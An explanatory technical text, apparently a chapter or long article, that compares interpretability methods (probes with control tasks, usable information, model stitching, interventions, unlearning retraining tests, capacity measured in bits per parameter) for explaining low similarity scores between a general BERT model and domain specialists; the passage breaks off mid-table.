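Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the general model distinguishes fiction from non-fiction. The researcher runs both models on the same labelled reviews and records each model's vectors at one layer. Without changing either model's weights, the researcher then trains a probe on each model's vectors to predict the label. If the two probes do equally well on reviews of books that were not in their training data, the information is readable from the general model, even if the two models have a low similarity score.

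However, a probe may succeed because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a model's vectors lose nothing about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

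| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random labels, so its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

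Control tasks can also change the result of a comparison. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to recognise from the first layer. Similarly, a probe might do better on the specialist than on the general model only because individual books are easier to recognise from the specialist's vectors. To check this, the researcher could give all reviews of the same book the same random label, and run this control task on both models.

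A probe's control must test for the shortcut the probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For book reviews, shuffling star ratings among reviews of the same book would show how much of a probe's success at predicting ratings comes from recognising the book.

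Some researchers dispute that control tasks are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but always has the same label in a control task, and that the ideal model for such a task would be a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the study, although another test had shown the opposite. The researchers question the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

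### Usable information

Accuracy also ignores how confident a probe is. *Usable information* takes this into account, and it makes explicit which kinds of probe are allowed. Let $Z$ be a model's vectors, $Y$ the property of interest and $\mathcal{V}$ a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. Almudévar and Ortega define the usable information as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = L_{\varnothing} - L_{Z}$$

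Usable information is the lowest average loss that predictors in the family can reach without the vectors, minus the lowest they can reach with the vectors.

Suppose half the reviews are of fiction. Without the vectors, the best predictor gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 1 bit. The other figures in this invented example assume that a probe's confidence matches its accuracy, so a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time always gives its answer a probability of 0.9.

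| Vectors | Family of probes | Correct answers | Loss in bits | Usable information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Specialist | Linear | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| General model | Linear | 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| General model | One small hidden layer | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |

With linear probes, the general model seems to have only about half as much information as the specialist. The nonlinear probe recovers the rest, which suggests that the general model holds some of the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. But the nonlinear probe might have worked out the answer from the review's wording, which the vectors partly preserve. To rule this out, the researcher can measure what the vectors add to a simpler source $W$, such as a count of the words in the review:

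$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid W) = L_{W} - L_{W,Z}$$

If the best loss is 0.60 bits with word counts alone ($L_{W}$) and 0.42 with word counts and vectors together ($L_{W,Z}$), the vectors add 0.18 bits. Probes can also be scored by *description length*, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this avoids the tuning that selective probes require.

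Even a model with random weights may preserve enough of a review's wording for a probe to identify the book as fiction. A test for stored knowledge about books therefore needs a property that the input does not reveal. For example, a researcher could give both models only the titles of novels and train a probe on each model's representations to predict the decade of publication. The researcher would then test each probe on titles that were not used in training and whose wording gives no clue to their age.

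Two probes can also be equally accurate but disagree about individual reviews. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) trained a linear classifier on each of two systems and correlated the classifiers' outputs image by image. Classifiers trained on brain recordings from two monkeys reached 94 and 92 per cent accuracy, but the correlation between their outputs was only about 0.57. The correlation between the monkeys and 43 image networks averaged 0.29. If applied to fiction, this method would compare the general model and the specialist only on the direction relevant to that question, which avoids the main weakness of a score that averages over many targets.

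### When probes and SVCCA disagree

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) applied both methods to the same network during training. They trained a recurrent language model on over 227 million words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia, saving it after each of 50 passes through the data. They trained probes on each saved version to predict parts of speech, word meanings and topics. They also used SVCCA to compare the language model with separate networks trained only to predict those labels, much as Zhao and colleagues compare a general model with specialists.

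The probes' scores stayed fairly stable throughout training, while SVCCA showed large changes in the representations and the model's word predictions improved. Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. Their probes had a hidden layer and no control task, so the probes may have memorised which label usually goes with each word. Alternatively, the labels may have been readable from early on, with later training only rearranging the vectors. Both results would then be accurate, since the probes measured whether the labels could be read and SVCCA measured how much the vectors changed.

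SVCCA scores between two language models with the same design and training data but different starting weights never rose much above 0.64. The language model was also less similar to a network trained on true topic labels than to one trained on shuffled labels. Saphra and Lopez took this to mean that the language model had discarded the context needed to identify a topic. A low SVCCA score can't establish this by itself. Probes with suitable controls could test whether the topic could still be read from the model's representations.

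If a well-controlled probe recovers a property equally well from both models, then for that property neither the generalisation reading nor the capacity reading explains the low score, because both assume the information is absent. If the probe succeeds only on the specialist, the general model may lack the information, or it may store it in another layer or in a form that requires another kind of probe.

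### Stitching in both directions

Stitching tests for everything a model's later layers need to make their predictions, rather than for one property at a time as a probe does. To stitch the general model into the specialist, the researcher feeds the general model's vectors through a linear map into the specialist's later layers, and trains only the map. The combined model then predicts hidden words in new book reviews.

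Almudévar and Ortega prove that the resulting rise in loss measures usable information. Let $Z_G$ and $Z_S$ be the vectors of the general model and the specialist, and let $Y$ be the hidden word. If $L_S$ is the specialist's own loss and $L_{G \to S}$ is the lowest loss that any allowed map can achieve, then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_S \to Y \mid Z_G) = \max\left(0,\ L_{G \to S} - L_S\right)$$

The gap is the information about hidden words that the specialist's vectors provide and the general model's do not. The family $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the specialist's later layers, with or without a map in front of them, so a gap can mean either that the general model's vectors lack the information or that these layers can't use it in the form it takes there.

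Suppose the specialist's loss is 2.61 and the stitched model's is 2.91, a gap of 0.30. In the opposite direction, suppose the general model's loss is 2.81 with its own vectors and 2.79 with the specialist's. There is no gap, because the specialist's vectors provide everything the general model's later layers can use. These invented results would suggest that the general model lacks information the specialist has. A researcher who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the two models were equivalent.

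| General model into specialist | Specialist into general model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Both hold the information needed to guess the hidden words, despite the low similarity score |
| Fails | Works | The general model lacks information that the specialist has |
| Works | Fails | The general model has information that the specialist lacks |
| Fails | Fails | Each lacks something, or no suitable map exists, or training did not find it |

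In the second row, both readings remain possible. If the general model with its own later layers still predicts book reviews as well as the specialist does, it apparently does not need the missing information, which supports the generalisation reading. If it predicts them worse, it may have lacked capacity or never learned the information.

Almudévar and Ortega trained stitches in both directions between pairs of layers from their 58 image models, which covered 14 designs. They compared how much of the receiving model's accuracy each stitch preserved. The difference between directions was most often close to zero, but it was large for many pairs. They show only the distribution of these differences and don't state how many pairs were clearly unequal.

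Another experiment tested the same representations on 100 narrow image classes and on the 20 broad groups that contain them. Similarity was higher for the broad groups, with rare exceptions that the paper attributes to noise in training the stitches. For book reviews, the researcher should therefore compute the stitching gap separately for book-specific words, as with the ordinary loss.

### Stitching models that use different information

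Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that successful stitching does not show that two models capture similar information. They trained one network to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They then fed the colour network's vectors through a learned map into the digit network's later layers, training and testing the map only on colour patches, which contained no digits. The digit network had been 99.0 per cent accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100 per cent accurate on colours.

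Stitching can succeed even with random vectors. Smith and colleagues made clusters of random vectors, one for each class, and trained a map to feed them into the later layers of a network that classifies photographs. The network's accuracy on photographs was 76.13 per cent, but it classified the random vectors with 100 per cent accuracy at the three deepest points where they tried stitching. They think this worked because the vectors were well clustered, so the map only had to send each cluster to a region that the later layers associated with some class. They also warn that stitching can fail even when a good map exists, because training may not find it.

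These results are consistent with the formula from Almudévar and Ortega, which concerns information about the correct answer. In the stitching test the correct answers were colours, so the colour network had complete information about them. It had no information about the shapes of digits, but the test did not require any. Successful stitching on book reviews would likewise show that the general model has enough information to guess the hidden words, but not that it relies on the same clues as the specialist.

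Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, respond with a stricter test:

1. *Find an equivalent input.* For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first model represents it almost exactly as it represents the original image.
2. *Train the map on these equivalents.* The combined model learns to match what the second model does when it processes the same altered images.
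3. *Test on ordinary images.* If the two models ignore different things, the second model will treat the altered images differently from the originals, and the map will fail on ordinary images.

Athanasiadis and colleagues applied this test to two networks, one that recognised objects from a coloured pixel added to each photograph and one trained on ordinary photographs. Ordinary stitching made the two look very similar in the deeper layers. Under the stricter test, their similarity quickly fell to chance, while networks that differed only in their starting weights remained much more similar. The researchers acknowledge that no independent standard of similarity exists to show which test is right, and that they studied only image classifiers. Their method would be hard to transfer to text, because a word can't change gradually the way a pixel can.

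A simpler check works for any kind of data. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much the map learns by itself. For book reviews, the model trained only on the other four product categories would be an even stricter comparison. If it stitches into the book specialist as well as the general model does, the general model's success is not evidence that it stores information learned from book reviews.

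### Changing the information and watching the predictions

Neither probes nor stitches show what the general model does with its own information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes information that can be read from a model from information the model uses. It cites earlier work in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their training task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy did not necessarily match the property's importance to the model. The paper recommends testing whether a model uses some information by removing or changing that information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

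For a linear probe, the removal is simple. Let $w$ be the direction that separates fiction from non-fiction, scaled to length 1. The researcher replaces each vector $x$ at the chosen layer with

$$x' = x - (x^\top w)\,w$$

and lets the model finish its computation. A new probe trained on the altered vectors shows whether the information is really gone, since other directions may carry it too. The researcher also removes other directions of similar variance, because any damage to the vectors might affect the predictions.

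The researcher can also shift the vectors from the fiction side to the non-fiction side instead of removing the information. This test is more specific because the researcher can predict what should change. "Novel" and "characters" should become less likely as hidden words, "appendix" should become more likely, and the likelihood of words such as "friend" should hardly change. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann used a shift of this kind on their two-question network.

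A large effect does not establish what role the information plays. In zebra finches, Hu and colleagues note, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but permanently destroying it has only a temporary effect. The immediate disruption comes partly from the shock to other regions and partly from the loss of what the silenced region does. A small effect is ambiguous too. When researchers disable attention heads, the components of a transformer that combine information from different words, later components can partly compensate. Researchers would therefore do well to repeat the intervention at several layers and on both models before concluding that the general model does not use the information.

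If the shift changes book-specific predictions as expected, the general model both stores and uses the information, and neither reading explains the low score. If a probe can recover the information but changing it doesn't affect the predictions or the loss, the model may be predicting book reviews from general patterns. This resembles the generalisation reading, except that the specialised information is present.

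### Retraining on some facts to see whether others return

A model can also store facts that it doesn't express. Researchers have studied this problem in *machine unlearning*, which tries to make a trained model forget part of what it has learned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether the facts were gone or only harder to access. Linear probes can't distinguish these cases, because they read only the vectors a model produces for particular inputs. For one unlearning method, probes did not reach high accuracy even though certain prompts could still extract the facts.

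Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of what the weights would have been if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should not have predictably different weights. Measuring this directly would be impractical, so they used a test based on retraining:

1. *Choose independent facts.* Knowing some of them should not help anyone guess the rest. One set consisted of events from the twentieth century and the years in which they happened.
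2. *Apply an unlearning method to all of them,* while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.
3. *Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts,* a total of 628 multiple-choice questions.
4. *Test it on the remaining 157 questions,* which the retraining did not include.

If accuracy rises on questions that were left out of the retraining, the retraining can't have taught the model those answers, so the weights must still have contained them. Deeb and Roger divided this accuracy by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining and called the result the recovery rate.

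Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. For facts that the model had learned in its main training, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent whenever unlearning had largely preserved other abilities. For invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model in a short additional round of training, one method again had a high recovery rate, but the other two had rates below 35 per cent. The questions had four possible answers, so guessing alone gives 25 per cent accuracy, and a low recovery rate may represent little or no recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that the additional training made only superficial changes that were easy to reverse.

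They also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden rather than removed. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98 per cent accurate. They then trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays, so the weights that stored them did not change. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 per cent, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent. However, failing to recover facts this way does not prove that they were removed. If each fact were hidden in a different place, retraining on some might not recover the rest.

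### Similarity scores in later unlearning studies

Later studies of unlearning often use similarity scores too, in some cases to compare the altered model with a reference model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found, using CKA, that unlearning does not necessarily bring a model closer to this reference. The researchers conclude that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the reference's internal representations. Two models can therefore both lack certain information and still have a low similarity score.

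*Erase at the Core* (2026) treats a low CKA score between the original and altered models as a sign of stronger forgetting. By itself, this has the same weakness as treating a low score with a specialist as a sign of missing information. But the paper also reports an index that estimates how much information about the forgotten labels remains in the vectors, relative to a retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) distinguishes forgetting in a model's outputs from forgetting in its representations, and checks its CKA results with SVCCA and at several layers.

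*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used CKA and other similarity measures to compare language models' internal states after unlearning and again after relearning. The changes largely reversed with some methods but persisted with others. A return to the original state suggests that unlearning had only displaced the information. A lasting change is harder to interpret, because a model may relearn the same facts but represent them differently.

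### Applying the retraining test to book reviews

For the general model, the facts could be characters' names from novels in the book reviews. The researcher would choose names that the model fails to supply, retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. The model trained only on the other four product categories should get the same retraining, to show how much improvement comes from practice at the task. This differs from testing whether the general model has room to learn new facts, because the names in the final test were already in its original training data.

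If the general model then gives many more of the untouched names than the comparison model, it had already stored them. The capacity reading would be wrong about those names, and so would the generalisation reading, even if the model had previously predicted book reviews well without them.

If the names do not return, that is weaker evidence that they are missing than it would be in an unlearning study. In that kind of study, one procedure suppressed all the facts together, so retraining on some could undo the suppression of others. Nobody suppressed the names in the general model, which might fail to express each one for a different reason. But if probes, stitching and retraining all fail to find the information in the general model and succeed on the specialist, it is probably missing. The researcher then has to find out whether the general model had enough capacity to store it.

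## Testing whether the model had room to store the information

Tests on a single trained model cannot show whether it ran out of room, because capacity is what the model could have stored. The researcher has to change either the model's size or the amount of information it must learn, then check whether the missing information appears.

### Changing the size of the general model

For book reviews, the experiment takes four steps:

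1. *Train general models of several sizes* on the same mixture, with the same rule for when to stop. Each size may need its own learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), because larger models usually need smaller updates.
2. *Keep the specialists the same.* One group of full-size book specialists serves for every comparison, so only the general model changes size, unlike in the BERT study.
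3. *Measure three things at each size:* performance on book reviews, the results of probes for book-specific facts, and similarity to the specialists.
4. *Plot all three against the number of parameters,* with several training runs at each size.

Wider models can score higher by chance, so the researcher should compare each similarity score with the score expected by chance at that model's width. Alternatively, the researcher can add layers and keep the width fixed. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that deep and wide models stored about the same amount of information per parameter, as long as they had at least two layers.

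The explanations for a low score predict different patterns as the general model grows.

| Explanation | Performance on book reviews | Probes for book-specific facts | Similarity to the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation reading | Level with the specialists, even at small sizes | Poor at every size | Low at every size |
| Capacity reading | Worse than the specialists at small sizes, then catches up | Improve along with performance | Probably rises, but may stay low |
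| Stored in another form | Level with the specialists | Good | Low |
| Never learned, although there was room | Worse than the specialists, even at large sizes | Poor | Low |

Similarity is the least useful of the three measurements, because a larger model may store the missing facts but arrange them differently. Even if performance clearly improves with size, the small model might have had room for the facts but needed more training to learn them, since larger models learn more from the same training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts considerably more effectively than models with 1 billion.

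Varying the amount of information in the training data helps to separate these cases. Suppose a researcher adds facts about invented novels to the reviews, and the model can store 4 million bits of this information. If the facts contain 2, 4, 8 and 16 million bits in successive experiments, and each fact appears the same number of times in every experiment, the model should store 2, 4, 4 and 4 million bits. A total that stops rising is better evidence of a storage limit than a low score on any one set of facts.

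### How researchers measure capacity in bits

A model stores one bit about something when it halves the number of equally likely possibilities. To measure how many bits a whole model can hold, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly.

*How much do language models memorize?* used random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was a random choice from 2,048, which takes 11 bits to specify. A string therefore contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. For $N$ strings, the amount stored is

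$$\text{stored bits} = 704\,N\ -\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to string $i$. A string that the model predicts with certainty adds the full 704 bits, and one that it can only guess at adds nothing. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger collections until the total stopped rising, and took the highest total as its capacity.

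The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and followed the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased storage by only 9 per cent. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights. Too little training also lowers them. One model trained on 8 million strings, with only about 256 passes over each, stored little more than half as much as it did when trained on smaller collections.

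Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model stores about facts instead of strings. They generated biographies of imaginary people and chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Together with a choice of pronoun, these facts contain 47.6 bits of information per person. They estimated how much a model had learned from its loss on the facts, leaving out the surrounding words. For example, a model that narrows a birth city from 200 possibilities to two equally likely ones has stored $\log_2(200/2) \approx 6.6$ bits about it.

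When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all the facts if holding them all required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. When each fact had appeared only 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the trained models' parameters to 8 bits each made almost no difference, but compressing them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A compressed general model may therefore have lost facts it once had room for.

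The difference between 2 and 3.6 bits probably comes from what each method counts. The method that uses random strings counts every token. A model that learns biographies also has to learn English sentences and connect each fact with a name, but the 2-bit figure doesn't include this. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored slightly less when each person had only one fixed biography, and they attribute this to models using capacity to memorise sentence structures.

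Estimates from 2026 still differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-data method to much smaller transformers, which had to memorise random labels. Over 96 training runs at six widths, capacity again rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter. The smallest of these models stored fewer than 5,000 bits, so the result may not apply to larger ones. It still shows that bits per parameter depend on the model and the task, so an estimate for a new model should cover a wide range.

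When the researchers repeated the random-string experiments with text from the web, models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With still more data, the models stored less about individual passages and became better at predicting new text. According to one theory the researchers describe, a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. A general model might therefore generalise because it lacks room, in which case both readings would be correct.

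### An estimate for the BERT models

These figures allow a rough check on whether the models of product reviews could have run out of room. Zhao and colleagues do not report the widths of the smaller models, but the design of BERT makes an estimate possible. A transformer like BERT has about $12d^2$ weights in each layer, where $d$ is the width, and one vector of length $d$ for each entry in its vocabulary. With 12 layers and BERT's standard vocabulary of about 30,500 tokens, the number of parameters is roughly

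$$P \approx 144\,d^2 + 31{,}000\,d$$

This gives 109 million parameters at the full width of 768, close to the published 110 million. The width must be a multiple of 12, because the model divides each vector among 12 attention heads. The multiple nearest to a tenth of 768 is 72, which gives 3.0 million parameters, less than 3 per cent of the full-width total. The layers keep less than 1 per cent of their parameters, because their size depends on the square of the width. Vocabulary accounts for three quarters of the parameters that remain in the model.

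| | Full-size model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 768 | 72 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 3.0 million |
| Capacity at 0.8 bits per parameter | 88 million bits | 2.4 million bits |
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 220 million bits | 6.0 million bits |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 400 million bits | 11 million bits |

The information in the reviews is harder to estimate because the study does not report their length. The full-size model's loss of 2.436 corresponds to about 3.5 bits per hidden token, a rough measure of the information each token adds beyond what a model can infer from the rest. If the reviews average 100 tokens, the 50,000 reviews would contain $50{,}000 \times 100 \times 3.5 = 17.5$ million bits, and the 10,000 book reviews 3.5 million.

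On these assumptions, the full-size model could have memorised every review several times over. Even if every review filled BERT's maximum input of 512 tokens, the total would be 90 million bits, about the same as the lowest estimate of the model's capacity. A general shortage of room is therefore unlikely to explain the model's similarity score of 0.36.

The smallest general model could not have memorised all 50,000 reviews, although a specialist of the same size might have had room for its 10,000. But there are two reasons to doubt that lack of room explains the general model's high loss. First, the loss fell sharply when the training data doubled, so room cannot have been the only limit. Second, the model did not need to memorise whole reviews. Storing one character's name from a list of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so storing one name for every book review would take about 133,000 bits,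 or about 2 per cent of the model's capacity at 2 bits per parameter.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- *The smaller models' design.* The formula assumes that the inner part of each layer shrinks with the width. If it kept its standard size, the smallest model would have nearly 8 million parameters. If "10 per cent capacity" refers to parameters instead of width, it would have 11 million and could probably have memorised all the reviews.
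- *The type of model.* The published figures come from models that predict every token from the ones before it. BERT predicts only hidden tokens, usually about 15 per cent of them on each pass, and may store less per parameter.
- *The information per token.* A figure based on hidden tokens may be too low, because the model can use the words on both sides. It may also be too high, because a better model of English would find the same reviews easier to predict.

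### Why a model with enough room may still ignore a small domain

A general model can have ample total capacity and still learn almost nothing from one part of its data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li with educational web pages. They varied model size and the share of biographies in the training text, then checked whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

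Models with 70 million parameters, trained on biographies of 320,000 people, learned almost none of the facts while the share was 25 per cent or less. Their accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30 per cent. For models with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30 per cent and then reached 80 per cent at a share of 40 per cent. Accuracy also rose suddenly when the researchers kept the share fixed and made the models larger.

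By a simple estimate, the smaller models had enough total capacity for the biographies. The 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits, at about 47 bits per person. A 70-million-parameter model can hold 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so the biographies would have taken up about a tenth of its capacity. Gu and colleagues also trained a model of this size for longer, with biographies making up 20 per cent of the training data, but its accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

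They explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size with whatever is most valuable. Training reduces the average loss over the whole mixture, so capacity goes where it reduces that average most. If $r$ is the share of specialised data, the next bit of capacity goes to specialised facts only if

$$r\,g_{\text{specialised}}\ >\ (1-r)\,g_{\text{other}}$$

where each $g$ is how much one more bit of capacity would reduce the loss on that kind of data. Suppose a bit reduces the loss by 3 units on specialised data and 1 unit on other data. At a share of 20 per cent, specialised facts are worth 0.6 and the rest 0.8, so the model keeps learning about the rest. At 30 per cent, the values are 0.9 and 0.7, and the specialised facts win. A larger model crosses the threshold at a smaller share because it has already learned the most useful things about the other data. If the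 next bit reduced the loss on other data by only 0.5, specialised facts would win at 20 per cent too, by 0.6 to 0.4.

A bigger model would then learn the facts, as the capacity explanation predicts, but so would a model of the same size trained on a different data mixture. This difference matters when deciding how to respond to a low score, because changing the mixture may be much cheaper than training a larger model.

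Each product category supplied 20 per cent of the reviews in the BERT study, but Gu and colleagues' thresholds do not apply directly to those reviews. Every fact in their biographies appeared equally often, which helps to make the change at the threshold sudden. Reviewers mention some novels far more than others, so a general model would probably learn the popular ones first. The thresholds also appeared when the models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so a model can also fail to learn a general skill when examples of it make up only a small share of the data.

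Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect with a different kind of mixture. One eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, and the rest described so many other people that most of them appeared once at most. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, models stored 20 times less useful information per parameter than they did without the other text. Longer training helped here, and after 1,000 exposures the models stored only 1.3 times less than models that had 100 exposures and no other text. Gu and colleagues' result may have been different because models could always learn something more from web pages, but could learn little from people who hardly ever appeared.

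The seven eighths did no harm when they repeatedly described only 1,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li also added a special marker to the start of each useful biography, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia. The marker reduced the loss of capacity after 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, with no change in model size.

### Separating lack of room from other failures

These results suggest several changes a researcher can make without enlarging the general model. If one of these changes restores the missing facts without making the model lose others, the model had room for the missing facts.

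| Possible cause | Change to make at the same model size | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few exposures | Add more reviews of the same novels, in different words | The model supplies more of the names |
| Too small a share of the mixture | Raise the share of book reviews, or mark each one with its category | The model supplies more of the names, perhaps suddenly |
| Interference between domains | Replace another category with an equal amount of different text | The result depends on what the other text is |
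| Stopping early | Continue training on the same mixture | The model was still learning names when training stopped |

The BERT models plausibly had too few exposures. If a character's name appears in one review and training lasts for 200 passes, the model processes the name 200 times but predicts it only about 30 times, because the name is usually visible. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored only half as much as their full capacity even after 100 exposures.

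Interference means that training on one category undoes what the model learned from another, because both change the same weights. It can happen in a model with plenty of room, and it may be weaker in a larger model, so an improvement with size does not rule it out. The replacement text should also be about as difficult as the original, since easier text might leave more room for books.

Zhao and colleagues stopped training the BERT models when the average loss stopped improving, but the general model may still have been learning rare facts about books. A researcher could check this by saving the model at intervals during training and testing it on characters' names as well as ordinary words. Zhao and colleagues also trained no models larger than BERT-base because the average loss had levelled off, but performance on book-specific words may not have.

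The researcher can also remove some of the facts, by keeping book reviews at the same share of the mixture but drawing them from half as many novels, so that each name appears about twice as often. If the model was full, it should still store about the same total number of facts. If it stores more, the facts had been too rare for it to learn. Gu and colleagues did this with biographies when their share was low, and models memorised significantly more people's biographies from the smaller set. Rewriting the facts more compactly had a similar effect, because more of them fitted into the same amount of text.

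Lack of room is the best remaining explanation if none of these changes helps, the total amount of information stored stays the same as the researcher adds facts, and a larger model learns the missing information.

### Training the model further on the specialised data

A more direct test begins with the general model itself and tries to teach it the missing information. Unlike the test for hidden facts, which checks names left out of the retraining, this one checks the names that the retraining includes:

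1. *Record what the model can do now* in all five categories. The tests should include specific facts, such as the names of characters in films, as well as the average loss.
2. *Continue training on book reviews alone,* and repeat all the tests at intervals.
3. *Train another copy on the original mixture* for the same number of steps. If this copy also learns the missing names, the model only needed more training.
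4. *If the other categories get worse, start again from the original model* and mix reviews from those categories back in.

The last step is necessary because neural networks often lose earlier information when they train only on something new. Training only on book reviews doesn't reward the model for retaining information about battery life or shoe sizes, so it can overwrite that information even if the model has room elsewhere for the new facts.

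| Training on book reviews alone | Training with the old reviews mixed in | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the names and keeps the rest | Not needed | The model had room |
| Learns the names but loses other information | Learns the names and keeps the rest | The model had room, and training on books alone caused the forgetting |
| Learns the names but loses other information | Gains on books only by losing elsewhere, whatever the proportions | Lack of room is a strong candidate |
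| Does not learn the names | Does not learn the names | The training may be unsuitable, or the model may lack room |

Mixing in old reviews lowers the share of book reviews, possibly below a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found. The researcher should therefore try several proportions, showing each name as often as in the training on books alone. If the model does not learn even from book reviews alone, the learning rate may be too low, since many training schedules reduce it towards the end.

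The tests may still miss some forgetting. A model could forget thousands of film characters' names to make room for the names of characters in novels, while its loss on film reviews hardly changed. It could also make room by discarding information that none of the tests cover, such as the exact wording of old reviews. A successful result therefore shows that the new facts fit alongside everything the researcher tested, but it doesn't show that the model had unused space.

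If the model seems to improve on books only by getting worse on other categories, the researcher can repeat the procedure with a larger general model and the same proportions of old and new reviews. If the smaller model lacked room to store the information, the larger one should learn the same names and forget less. If it forgets just as much, the training method is a more likely cause than model size.

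## What similarity scores show about internal structure in other studies

After the BERT experiment, Zhao and colleagues applied the same comparison to a model of 33 languages and then to a model trained on more than 60 tasks. In both studies, they used similarity scores to describe how the model organises what it has learned, and they had to interpret low scores.

### More than 60 tasks in one model

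For *Layer by Layer*, Zhao and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They trained it further on instructions paired with correct answers (called instruction tuning), for tasks including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They also trained a specialist model for each task, starting from the same Llama 2. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

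The researchers compared two models by giving both the same instructions and recording each layer's vector for the last token, just before the model would begin its answer. They used linear CKA because some tasks had too few examples for SVCCA. They then used the scores to divide the tuned model's layers into three groups.

| Layers | Similarity of the tuned model to the specialists | Interpretation by Zhao and colleagues |
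|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Lower for many tasks than before tuning | "Shared" layers with general representations |
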